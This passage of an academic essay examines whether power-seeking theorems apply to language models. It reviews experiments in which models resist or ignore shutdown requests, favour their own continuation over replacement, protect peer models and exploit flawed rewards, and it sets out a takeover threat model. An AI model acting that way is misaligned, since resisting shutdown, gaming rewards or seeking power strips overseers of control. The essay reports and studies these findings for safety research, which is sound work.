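An agent's fear of failure matters less as success becomes more likely, and not at all once success is certain. A good alternative can still prevent power-seeking, but only if the agent values it more than the power it could gain. A short time horizon or a strong enough objection to seeking power can also prevent it, even when the agent would certainly succeed. The most important facts to establish about a very capable agent are therefore its time horizon and the strength of its objection. Developers can change the prediction for a weaker agent just as much by limiting its options, because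 this lowers its probability of success, p.

Carlsmith notes that an agent with many easy ways to take over could choose one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. If it objects only to lying, for example, it might take over without lying. But an agent that objects to people losing control of their future against their wishes would object to every route. Evidence that an agent is honest is therefore less reassuring than evidence that it objects to this loss of control, unless every available route requires dishonesty.

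Carlsmith argues that when a takeover would be easy, even a slight preference for having taken over could be enough to motivate an attempt, much as Tarsney found for absolute power. He thinks the first superintelligent agent might be in this position if AI capabilities rise very quickly, but he doesn't assume it would be. Other AI systems almost as capable would probably exist by then, and developers could use them to monitor the agent and improve security. This would lower the agent's chance of success unless the other systems helped it.

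## Whether the theorems apply to language models

Step 5 of the inference requires the formal environment to match the real one. A language model has at least two candidate formal environments. One contains only text, and the other contains the files, servers and people that the text affects. The theorems have different consequences in each.

### Text as the state

The usual MDP for a language model treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, include a stop token that ends the text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the latest word alone wouldn't be enough for a state, because it doesn't contain the history.

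The text only gets longer, so no state repeats and two different texts never become the same. The possible texts therefore form a tree. The branches that follow any two ordinary tokens have the same size and shape, so we can swap them in either direction. At every discount rate, each of the two tokens is therefore optimal for the same number of members of an orbit. In this model, a message asking for an administrator's password keeps no more options open than an equally long message about tulips.

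The stop token is different because nothing comes after it. Suppose there are only two ordinary tokens, a and b, and a text can contain at most three tokens. There are then 15 possible finished texts: one empty, two with one token, four with two and eight with three. Suppose also that reward depends only on the finished text, and that each text's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each text is equally likely to be the best, so stopping at once is best with probability 1/15, while starting with a and starting with b are each best with probability 7/15.

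| Tokens written so far | Finished texts still reachable | POWER | Chance that stopping now is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15/16 | 1/15 |
| 1 | 7 | 7/8 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |

(The POWER figures are for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate approaching 1. A finished text has a POWER of 1/2.)

This calculation relies on the average-reward result and treats each finished text as a terminal state that gives its own reward forever. In Han and Hu's model, every finished text instead leads to a single state with no further reward. Every policy then has a long-run average reward of zero, so the theorem can't distinguish between them. But their model gives each text's reward once, without discounting, which ranks the finished texts in the same order as giving it forever.

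Longer texts earn their reward later, so a discount rate (γ) below 1 breaks the symmetry between stopping and continuing. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, stopping at once is best about 25% of the time, compared with 7% without discounting.

With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 ordinary tokens, about 99.999% of the possible texts are as long as the limit allows. Without discounting, an optimal policy for random rewards would therefore nearly always write gibberish until it reached the limit. Trained models can answer a short question and stop, so the rewards and examples that shaped them must be very far from random.

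Developers also train models to stop. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to answers over a length limit and lowers that limit during training. Other methods subtract more reward the further an answer exceeds the limit.

Outputting the stop token isn't much like being switched off, though. The same network goes on to answer the next question, and avoiding the token would make its answers too long without making it dangerous.

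In this example, whether the model seeks power depends on what counts as an action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes training on human preferences as a single-step MDP in which the whole answer is one action. The example then has 15 actions, each of which ends the episode. The empty text is still best with probability 1/15, but every action leads to a state with a POWER of 1/2, so no action seeks more POWER than another. If the actions are tokens instead, with the same network and the same possible answers, writing "a" first leads to a POWER of 7/8 and stopping leads to 1/2.

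### Goals that depend on the whole history

The tied branches are an example of Turner's extension of the theorems beyond MDPs. The theorems apply to any agent that chooses among finitely many lotteries over outcomes and maximises expected utility, even if it can't see the whole state. But the results depend heavily on what counts as an outcome.

Turner's example is an agent that changes one pixel of an image at each step, and loses all influence over the image if it starts with the wrong pixel. We can count the outcomes by hand if there are two lights, both off, and three steps. At each step the agent switches one of the lights. If it chooses the first light at the start, the lights freeze after that switch and its later choices do nothing. Suppose the agent can always see whether the lights are frozen, and give each distinct outcome an independent random value:

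| What the agent's goal depends on | Outcomes if frozen | Outcomes if not frozen | Chance that avoiding the freeze is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it does and sees | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Everything it sees | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| What it sees at the end | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

If the goal depends on the agent's actions, pressing useless switches in different orders counts as reaching different outcomes. Freezing the lights therefore doesn't reduce the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for most goals of this kind would look like random twitching, with no tendency to seek power. The tendency appears when the goal depends only on the results of the actions.

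A text is a record of the model's own actions, so the text-only MDP is close to the first row. Stopping first is less likely to be best than starting with a or b only because the record ends when the model stops. If a program kept recording tokens after that, as in Ofer's example of an action log, there would be 27 possible records of three choices between a, b and stop. Nine of them would begin with stop, so the chance that stopping first is best would rise from 1/15 to 1/3, the same as for a or b.

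Some real rewards depend on what a model writes, regardless of its effects. A preference model scores the answer itself, and a rule against lying concerns the model's own statements. A reward for code that passes its tests depends more on the result. But all these rewards are highly structured, so a model trained on them could still have a reason to seek power, despite the tie among random goals.

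Ofer imagined a sales chatbot rewarded for the money its customers pay. The chatbot might find a message that manipulates a customer into seizing control of computers, which would secure the payments. Turner answered that if nothing in the world can prevent the chatbot from sending its next message, nothing in the world can add or remove options for it, so most goals don't favour any particular message. Ofer replied that the example was about one particular reward, not most rewards.

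Turner is right that most possible rewards in this environment give no reason for a takeover, and Ofer is right that a takeover can still be optimal for a chatbot with a reward that a company might really use. The danger in Ofer's example comes from a goal about money in the outside world, which the text-only model leaves out.

### The outside world as the state

Gunter and colleagues account for the outside world by giving each state two parts: the network's internal representation of its input, and information about the world that the network can't access. The network's policy depends only on the first part. After each action, the environment determines the next input.

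A character in a story can conquer the world without changing anything outside the text. Gunter and colleagues suspect that a language model without much further training would seek power mainly by continuing such a character's story, and that this is less dangerous than a system that uses a language model to pursue real-world goals. The character would probably carry on despite even obvious signs that its world was fictional, whereas an agent rewarded for real results has a reason to check whether its world is real.

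Descriptions of agents with tools usually use a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), an action is everything the model writes in one call. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the agent sees only a limited stretch of its history, so it may not know how much of the task it has finished.

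Partial observation can remove a tendency that the theorems would otherwise predict. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. One switches it off, and the other keeps it running and lets it finish any one of three tasks. If the four outcomes have independent random rewards, there is a 75% chance that the best one requires staying on. But an agent that can't tell the buttons apart has no reason to prefer either, whatever its rewards are.

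If the agent is 60% sure which button is which, the button that probably keeps it running is again better 75% of the time, whenever the best task is worth more than being off. The 2021 theorems don't cover this case, because pressing either button is now a gamble and neither set of gambles contains an exact copy of the other. The retargetability theorem does cover it. When being off is best, swapping its reward with that of any of the three tasks makes the agent switch to the button that probably keeps it running, which gives a majority of at least three to one.

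Gunter and colleagues describe a more general way to turn a partially observed problem into an ordinary MDP. The new states are the agent's possible beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to each state of the world. If the agent is also unsure how the world works, the modeller can combine all the worlds the agent considers possible into one large MDP and treat the agent as unsure which of these worlds it is in. The conversion is mathematically exact, but nobody has shown that a language model's internal activity amounts to a consistent set of probabilities.

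Memory enlarges the MDP further. If an agent keeps learning after release, its policy changes, but an MDP policy has to be fixed. Gunter and colleagues solve this by treating anything that changes as part of the state. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so letting just three weights change multiplies the number of states by about 281 trillion.

Yang and colleagues note that developers often cut a long text down to a fixed window or replace earlier turns with a summary. Different histories can then lead to the same state, so the tree has loops and the options after different actions can overlap. As with reversible actions, some of the theorems no longer apply.

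### Infinitely many states

The 2021 theorems require finitely many states. Text of limited length meets this requirement, but a realistic description of the world may not.

In the text example, suppose there is no maximum length and every finished text has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Then, for any given text, there is almost certainly another with a higher reward. Without discounting, this means there is no best text and so no optimal policy. Comparing orbit counts also fails, because infinitely many rearrangements of the rewards can favour each of two actions, and neither infinite number need be larger.

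A modeller can avoid this by rounding positions, times and beliefs until the number of states is finite. Gunter and colleagues expect their own results to carry over to continuous settings, and they point out that many of the extra states would never occur. But rounding is another choice about how to describe the states, and the majority in the orbit counts can depend on that choice.

### Episodes, discounting and copies

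In a board game, the rules determine when an episode ends, whereas a language model can end an episode itself by writing the stop token. Developers also set a maximum length, and an agent's environment can end the episode when a task is finished or has failed.

The discount rate, γ, is just as unsettled. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all software for training language models sets γ to 1, while *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) requires it to be below 1. The difference can be large over a long text. If γ is 0.999 per token and the reward comes with the last token, the reward for a correct 1,000-token answer is discounted to 37% of its full value at the start, compared with 99% for a ten-token answer.

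The discount rate used in training applies only within an episode, so even a rate of 1 gives no weight to the next day when the tasks last ten minutes. A rate of 1 therefore doesn't imply an extremely patient agent, the kind most likely to benefit from keeping its options open. Predictions about the trained network depend on the discount rate in its learned goal, if it has such a goal, and developers don't set that rate directly.

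It is also unclear which event counts as shutdown. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, so ending one conversation leaves the other copies running. Retiring the model would stop them all, but a copy working on a short task may never face a decision about retirement.

If an agent only wants its task finished, letting another copy take over might be nearly as good as continuing itself. Suppose the agent would succeed with probability 95% if it kept running, and the copy would succeed with probability 90%. Resisting shutdown then raises the chance of success by only five percentage points if the copy is certain to take over, but by 95 points if nobody would. An agent that valued its own continued operation would have an additional reason to resist in both cases.

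*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an ordinary MDP is not enough when several agents interact. The replacement is a Markov game, in which the next state depends on every agent's actions and each agent has its own reward function. Copies of one model fit awkwardly even into this framework because they act separately but share weights, so an update based on one copy's behaviour changes all of them.

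### Which reward function to use

The theorems rearrange a reward function, so applying them to a language model requires identifying one. The early stages of training don't provide one. During pretraining, the network predicts each token of an existing text, and the next token it sees comes from that text regardless of its prediction. Its outputs therefore don't affect which states it visits, and it has no options to preserve. The same is true of fine-tuning on example answers.

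Reinforcement learning does reward the model's own outputs, but the reward usually has more than one part. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) gives a common formula for training on human preferences:

r(s, a) = β log π₀(a | s), plus R(x, y) if a finishes the text

Here R(x, y) is the score for the finished answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the reference model. Each token earns less reward the less likely the reference model was to write it. (The full objective also rewards varied outputs, and these two terms together penalize moving away from the reference model.) The reward function therefore contains the entire reference model, including everything it learned from human text. Rearranging rewards freely among texts would scramble the reference model's part of the reward too, and no developer would train on the resulting function.

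We could instead try to recover a reward function from the finished model. *TreeBoN* (2024) describes a result by Rafailov and colleagues in which the change in each token's log-probability, multiplied by a constant β, serves as an implicit reward. Suppose the reference model stops at a certain point with probability 50%, and the trained model does so with probability 90%. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.06, for stopping and 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about −0.16, for continuing. The trained model behaves as if stopping were worth 0.22 more than continuing.

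We can't conclude from this number that the network wants to stop. We could make the same calculation for any two networks that give every token nonzero probability, even if we made one by randomly changing the other. The result also doubles if we set β to 0.2, and it changes if we compare the trained model with the pretrained network instead of a later version. An implicit reward summarises how training changed the model's choices. To predict from it how the model will respond to a new kind of shutdown request, we would need a separate reason to think the same pattern continues.

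Thorstad mentions a related doubt but doesn't pursue it. Many arguments for instrumental convergence assume that AI systems are well described as having goals and optimising for them, and this may not be obvious. The text-only MDP doesn't help settle whether a language model has goals, since the model has a policy in that MDP either way.

### Whether the informal argument needs an exact fit

One reply is that the original concern still stands. As Gunter and colleagues note, a language model in planning software might still reason that it should keep running to get its task done. That reasoning doesn't depend on a finite state space or a majority of reward functions. Tarsney, who proved that power often fails to rank an agent's options, still thinks there is "something importantly right" about the idea that power is a convergent goal.

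The reply is correct, but it rests the prediction on different evidence. Predicting that an agent would resist shutdown because it wants to finish its task requires evidence about the agent's goal, beliefs and alternatives. The theorems describe idealised cases in which this kind of reasoning is valid. Neither the theorems nor the tie between tokens is evidence about whether a particular language model reasons this way.

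Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend beyond finite, fully observed MDPs, and Turner's later work shows that some of the mathematics does. A theorem that supported predictions about language-model agents would need several further things:

- a set of outcomes that matches the distinctions the network actually uses when it chooses, including whether it cares about its own actions or only their results
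- a description of how the network acts when it has forgotten part of its history or can't see the relevant facts
- a definition of shutdown that covers copies and later episodes
- a set of goals that training could plausibly produce, with some evidence about how likely each is
- a proof that still works when the options on each side are only roughly alike.

Retargetability avoids some of these difficulties. Turner and Tadepalli adopted it partly because the real world isn't fully observable. It is a property of the training process, so a researcher can apply it without writing down an MDP for the model. But the researcher has to show that changing an input to training, such as the data, redirects the model's behaviour, which for a large network means training it more than once.

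For a single finished model, Gunter and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of running it many times in a sandbox and recording how often it shuts down and how long it takes to do so. This requires no list of states or reward function, but the results may not carry over to situations the sandbox doesn't reproduce.

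## Experiments on trained agents and language models

Gunter and colleagues suggest running one finished model many times, which shows how that model responds to shutdown. But the theorems describe what holds for most reward functions, so testing whether they predict anything about trained systems requires many training runs with different rewards.

### What a direct test would involve

Suppose researchers take the robot with ten end states, one of which is shutdown, and train 1,000 copies from scratch. Each copy gets its own random arrangement of the same ten rewards. The researchers record which end state each copy settles in at several points in training, then repeat the experiment with larger networks and better algorithms.

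Counting the copies that stay on wouldn't be enough. About 100 of them will have their highest reward on shutdown, and the table shows what three kinds of behaviour would produce:

| Behaviour | Shut down, of the 100 rewarded most for it | Shut down, of the other 900 | Stay on overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an end state at random | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Settle where the reward is highest | 100 | 0 | 90% |
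| Never shut down | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Random choice and perfect optimisation give the same overall figure, so testing whether training brings policies closer to optimal (step 4) requires checking whether each copy's choice follows its own reward. Moving the trained copies to an unfamiliar environment would test what goals they had learned (step 3). Replacing the random rewards with rewards engineers wrote for real tasks would test whether the orbit count works as a probability (step 2).

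*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) used a population of this kind for another purpose, to train a network to predict how other agents behave. Some of its gridworld agents had randomly drawn rewards for four objects, but they planned their routes with value iteration and learned nothing. Others were trained networks, each with one preferred object. Relabelling the objects in what these trained agents observed made their group four times as large. This is an easy way to produce an orbit, but it doesn't test retargetability, because a relabelled copy of a finished agent switches objects automatically. Testing retargetability would require training each agent separately.

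### Off switches in small environments

The off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a single reward function. The short route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted. The agent earns the most reward by taking a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the policy-gradient algorithm A2C learned to resist shutdown in this setting, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed it. Q-learning values an action by the best move available afterwards, even if an interruption stops the agent from making that move, so interruptions needn't lower the value it assigns to a route. The A2C result supports step 4, and the difference between the two results shows that an agent's response to shutdown can depend on the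 algorithm even when the environment and reward stay the same.

Thornley and colleagues built gridworlds in which agents collect coins before a time limit and can press a button to delay shutdown. In a typical case, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button. An agent rewarded for the value of its coins does best to press the button every time. The researchers compared this ordinary reward with one designed to make agents neutral about how long they run. In run i of a series, collecting a coin of value c earns

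λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the basic reward for another long run and 1.69 times for a short one. The agent can't observe its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

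*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with this reward on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. On a scale where 1 means choosing evenly between two lengths, the networks scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the algorithm. For a single choice, picking one length 78% of the time and the other 22% would score about 0.75. The networks also collected more of the available coins than agents trained with the ordinary reward. The paper's first results for language models were less reliable. A correction in October 2026 reported that those results depended partly on the order of the answer options, and the researchers reran the experiments with larger models and a random order.

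These experiments weaken step 2. The designers changed only the reward, and the trained agents went from having a reason to delay shutdown to choosing almost evenly. The new reward depends on earlier runs, so it isn't a rearrangement of the old one, and counting rearrangements of the coin values would have missed it. But the designers also chose where to put the coins and the button, so the results don't show how often ordinary task rewards favour delay.

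### Reinforcement learning and power-seeking text

In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early attempt to measure power-seeking in richer settings. It used text adventure games to measure trade-offs between earning reward and behaving ethically, and it counted power-seeking among the harms. Each game rewarded its own fixed set of achievements, so the benchmark could show whether pursuing those achievements led to harmful choices, but not whether most other rewards would have done the same.

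*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In its benchmark of 76 tasks, a second model judges whether the tested model's answer expresses reasoning about things like evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in their pretraining, size and safety training.

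Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by running the benchmark on 16 checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. These are some of the results:

| Training stage | Answers marked as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 of 76 (25%) |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 29 (38%) |
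| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 (22%) |
| Final model | 9 (12%) |

The fall is better established than the rise. At step 200, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers, little better than chance, but by the end they agreed on 88%. A larger model from the same family also scored lower after reinforcement learning, falling from 36% to 22%. However, the researchers cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens. If the later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, the limit may have removed text that a judge would have marked.

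If the fall is real, it is evidence against the idea that more optimisation always brings more power-seeking, but not against step 4 as the theorems would apply it. The models were rewarded for answers that could be checked automatically, such as solutions to maths and programming problems. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers gives a model little direct incentive to preserve itself or acquire resources.

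Rewarding different behaviour can have the opposite effect. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated game against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to exploit the opponent and became more selfish in other tests, such as deciding how to divide money. The result suggests that a developer's choice of reward can change a model's behaviour well beyond the rewarded task, which is evidence for retargetability. However, selfishness isn't power-seeking, and the experiment doesn't show which rewards are common.

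### Models that avoid shutdown during a task

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

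Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if shutdown interfered with the task, and 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found in 2025 that clarifying the instructions further completely stopped the three models they tested from resisting shutdown. Their prompt told the models to prioritise shutdown and explained how to comply, which some models hadn't understood. The models still complied when the researchers added that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. They also complied under the original instructions if the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. The researchers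 did not test Grok 4, which had resisted most persistently.

This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, and that few if any valued survival for its own sake. Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only to carry on with its task, so the experiment does support the informal idea of instrumental convergence. It also gives some support to step 3, because the models seem to have acted on a goal. But the goal came from the prompt, and a sentence in the prompt could change it, so it is very different from a fixed reward function that a model carries from one situation to the next.

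Thorstad adds that complying with shutdown prevented no serious harm in this experiment, and that one study of one task can't support broad conclusions. He also attributes most of the problem to Grok 4. Grok 4 did account for most of the resistance that remained after the models were told to comply, but under the original instructions two other models resisted about as often.

### Shutdown requests in ordinary work

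In *ShutdownMod*, a larger study covering many tasks, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks at a computer's command line), and from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In the main experiment of 63,000 tests, the models could check whether a request came from an authorised person. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations.

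The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without any way to verify the request. In a third experiment, they hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Didn't comply, could verify | Didn't comply, couldn't verify | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
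| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

On this benchmark, Fable 5 complied with every shutdown request it could verify, failed to comply in nearly a quarter of tests when it couldn't verify the request, and obeyed only one hidden request. Much of its non-compliance therefore looks like caution about who was giving the order. Without such caution, a model that accepts every shutdown request is easy for an outsider to stop.

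Caution doesn't explain all the failures to comply. In the developer conversations, 61% of them came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Non-compliance was usually mild. When the models couldn't verify the request, 77% of the failures were cases where they carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay. Biyani and colleagues warn that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual motives, and the models gave no reason for about half of the failures on SWE-bench.

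The study gives limited support to step 3, since some models put the assigned task ahead of a verified order to stop. It weakens any forecast that a deployed model will probably resist because most possible goals favor resistance, since most of the models tested nearly always stopped when they could verify the order.

### How much models differ

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model considered every decision twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model favoured keeping the current system when it had that role, but favoured replacing it when it had the role of the replacement.

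The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. The two models scored similarly on a hard science test, at 83.4% and 85.7%. Across all 23 models, the correlation between the science score and the bias was only about −0.2. More reasoning reduced the bias in the models where the researchers varied it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the bias in 70% of decisions at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest.

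These results are evidence against a simple rule that more capable models show more self-preservation. But the models weren't facing replacement themselves, and a good actor or salesperson would also argue for whichever system they were told to play. The test may therefore measure how readily models take on a role.

Models also differ in whether they exploit a flawed reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in a simple boat race without telling them the goal. Stepping onto arrow tiles earns reward, but the intended task is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its score on the intended task from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking version scored without being told. This exploit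 isn't power-seeking, because it brings no lasting ability to do other things, and the same is true of the coding agents that looked up official solutions. But such differences between models are a reason to doubt that one probability could describe how all trained models behave, and step 2 would use the orbit count as such a probability.

### Why neither resistance nor compliance settles the matter

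If a model resists shutdown to finish its maths problems, we already know its goal and can predict its behaviour without counting other goals. As with the robot's 90 shutdown states, describing the computer differently could reverse whether most goals favour shutdown, without changing what the model does. The model's resistance is therefore not evidence that what most goals favour explains anything.

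Models may also protect AI systems for reasons the theorems don't cover. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. Saving another system doesn't generally keep more of a model's own options open. Whatever causes this behaviour, perhaps stories about loyal machines in the training text, might also cause some of the resistance that models show on their own behalf.

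Compliance is just as hard to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao also put their models in the 2017 off-switch environment without explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect safety score because it didn't avoid interruption. In its reasoning, however, it misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect. It moved straight onto the tile and, after being shut down, concluded that it had collected the object. A model that identified the tile correctly might have behaved differently.

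Models can also comply because they recognise a test, because they can't find a way to resist, or because their developers trained them to accept shutdown. None of these explanations would contradict the theorems. If 90% of the reward functions in an orbit favour staying on and developers reliably choose from the other 10%, every model will comply and the theorem will still be true, but step 2 will fail.

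Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests, which is plenty for estimating how the seven models respond to these requests. But the tests provide at most seven observations for estimating what share of possible training goals leads to resistance, and the developers didn't pick those models' goals at random.
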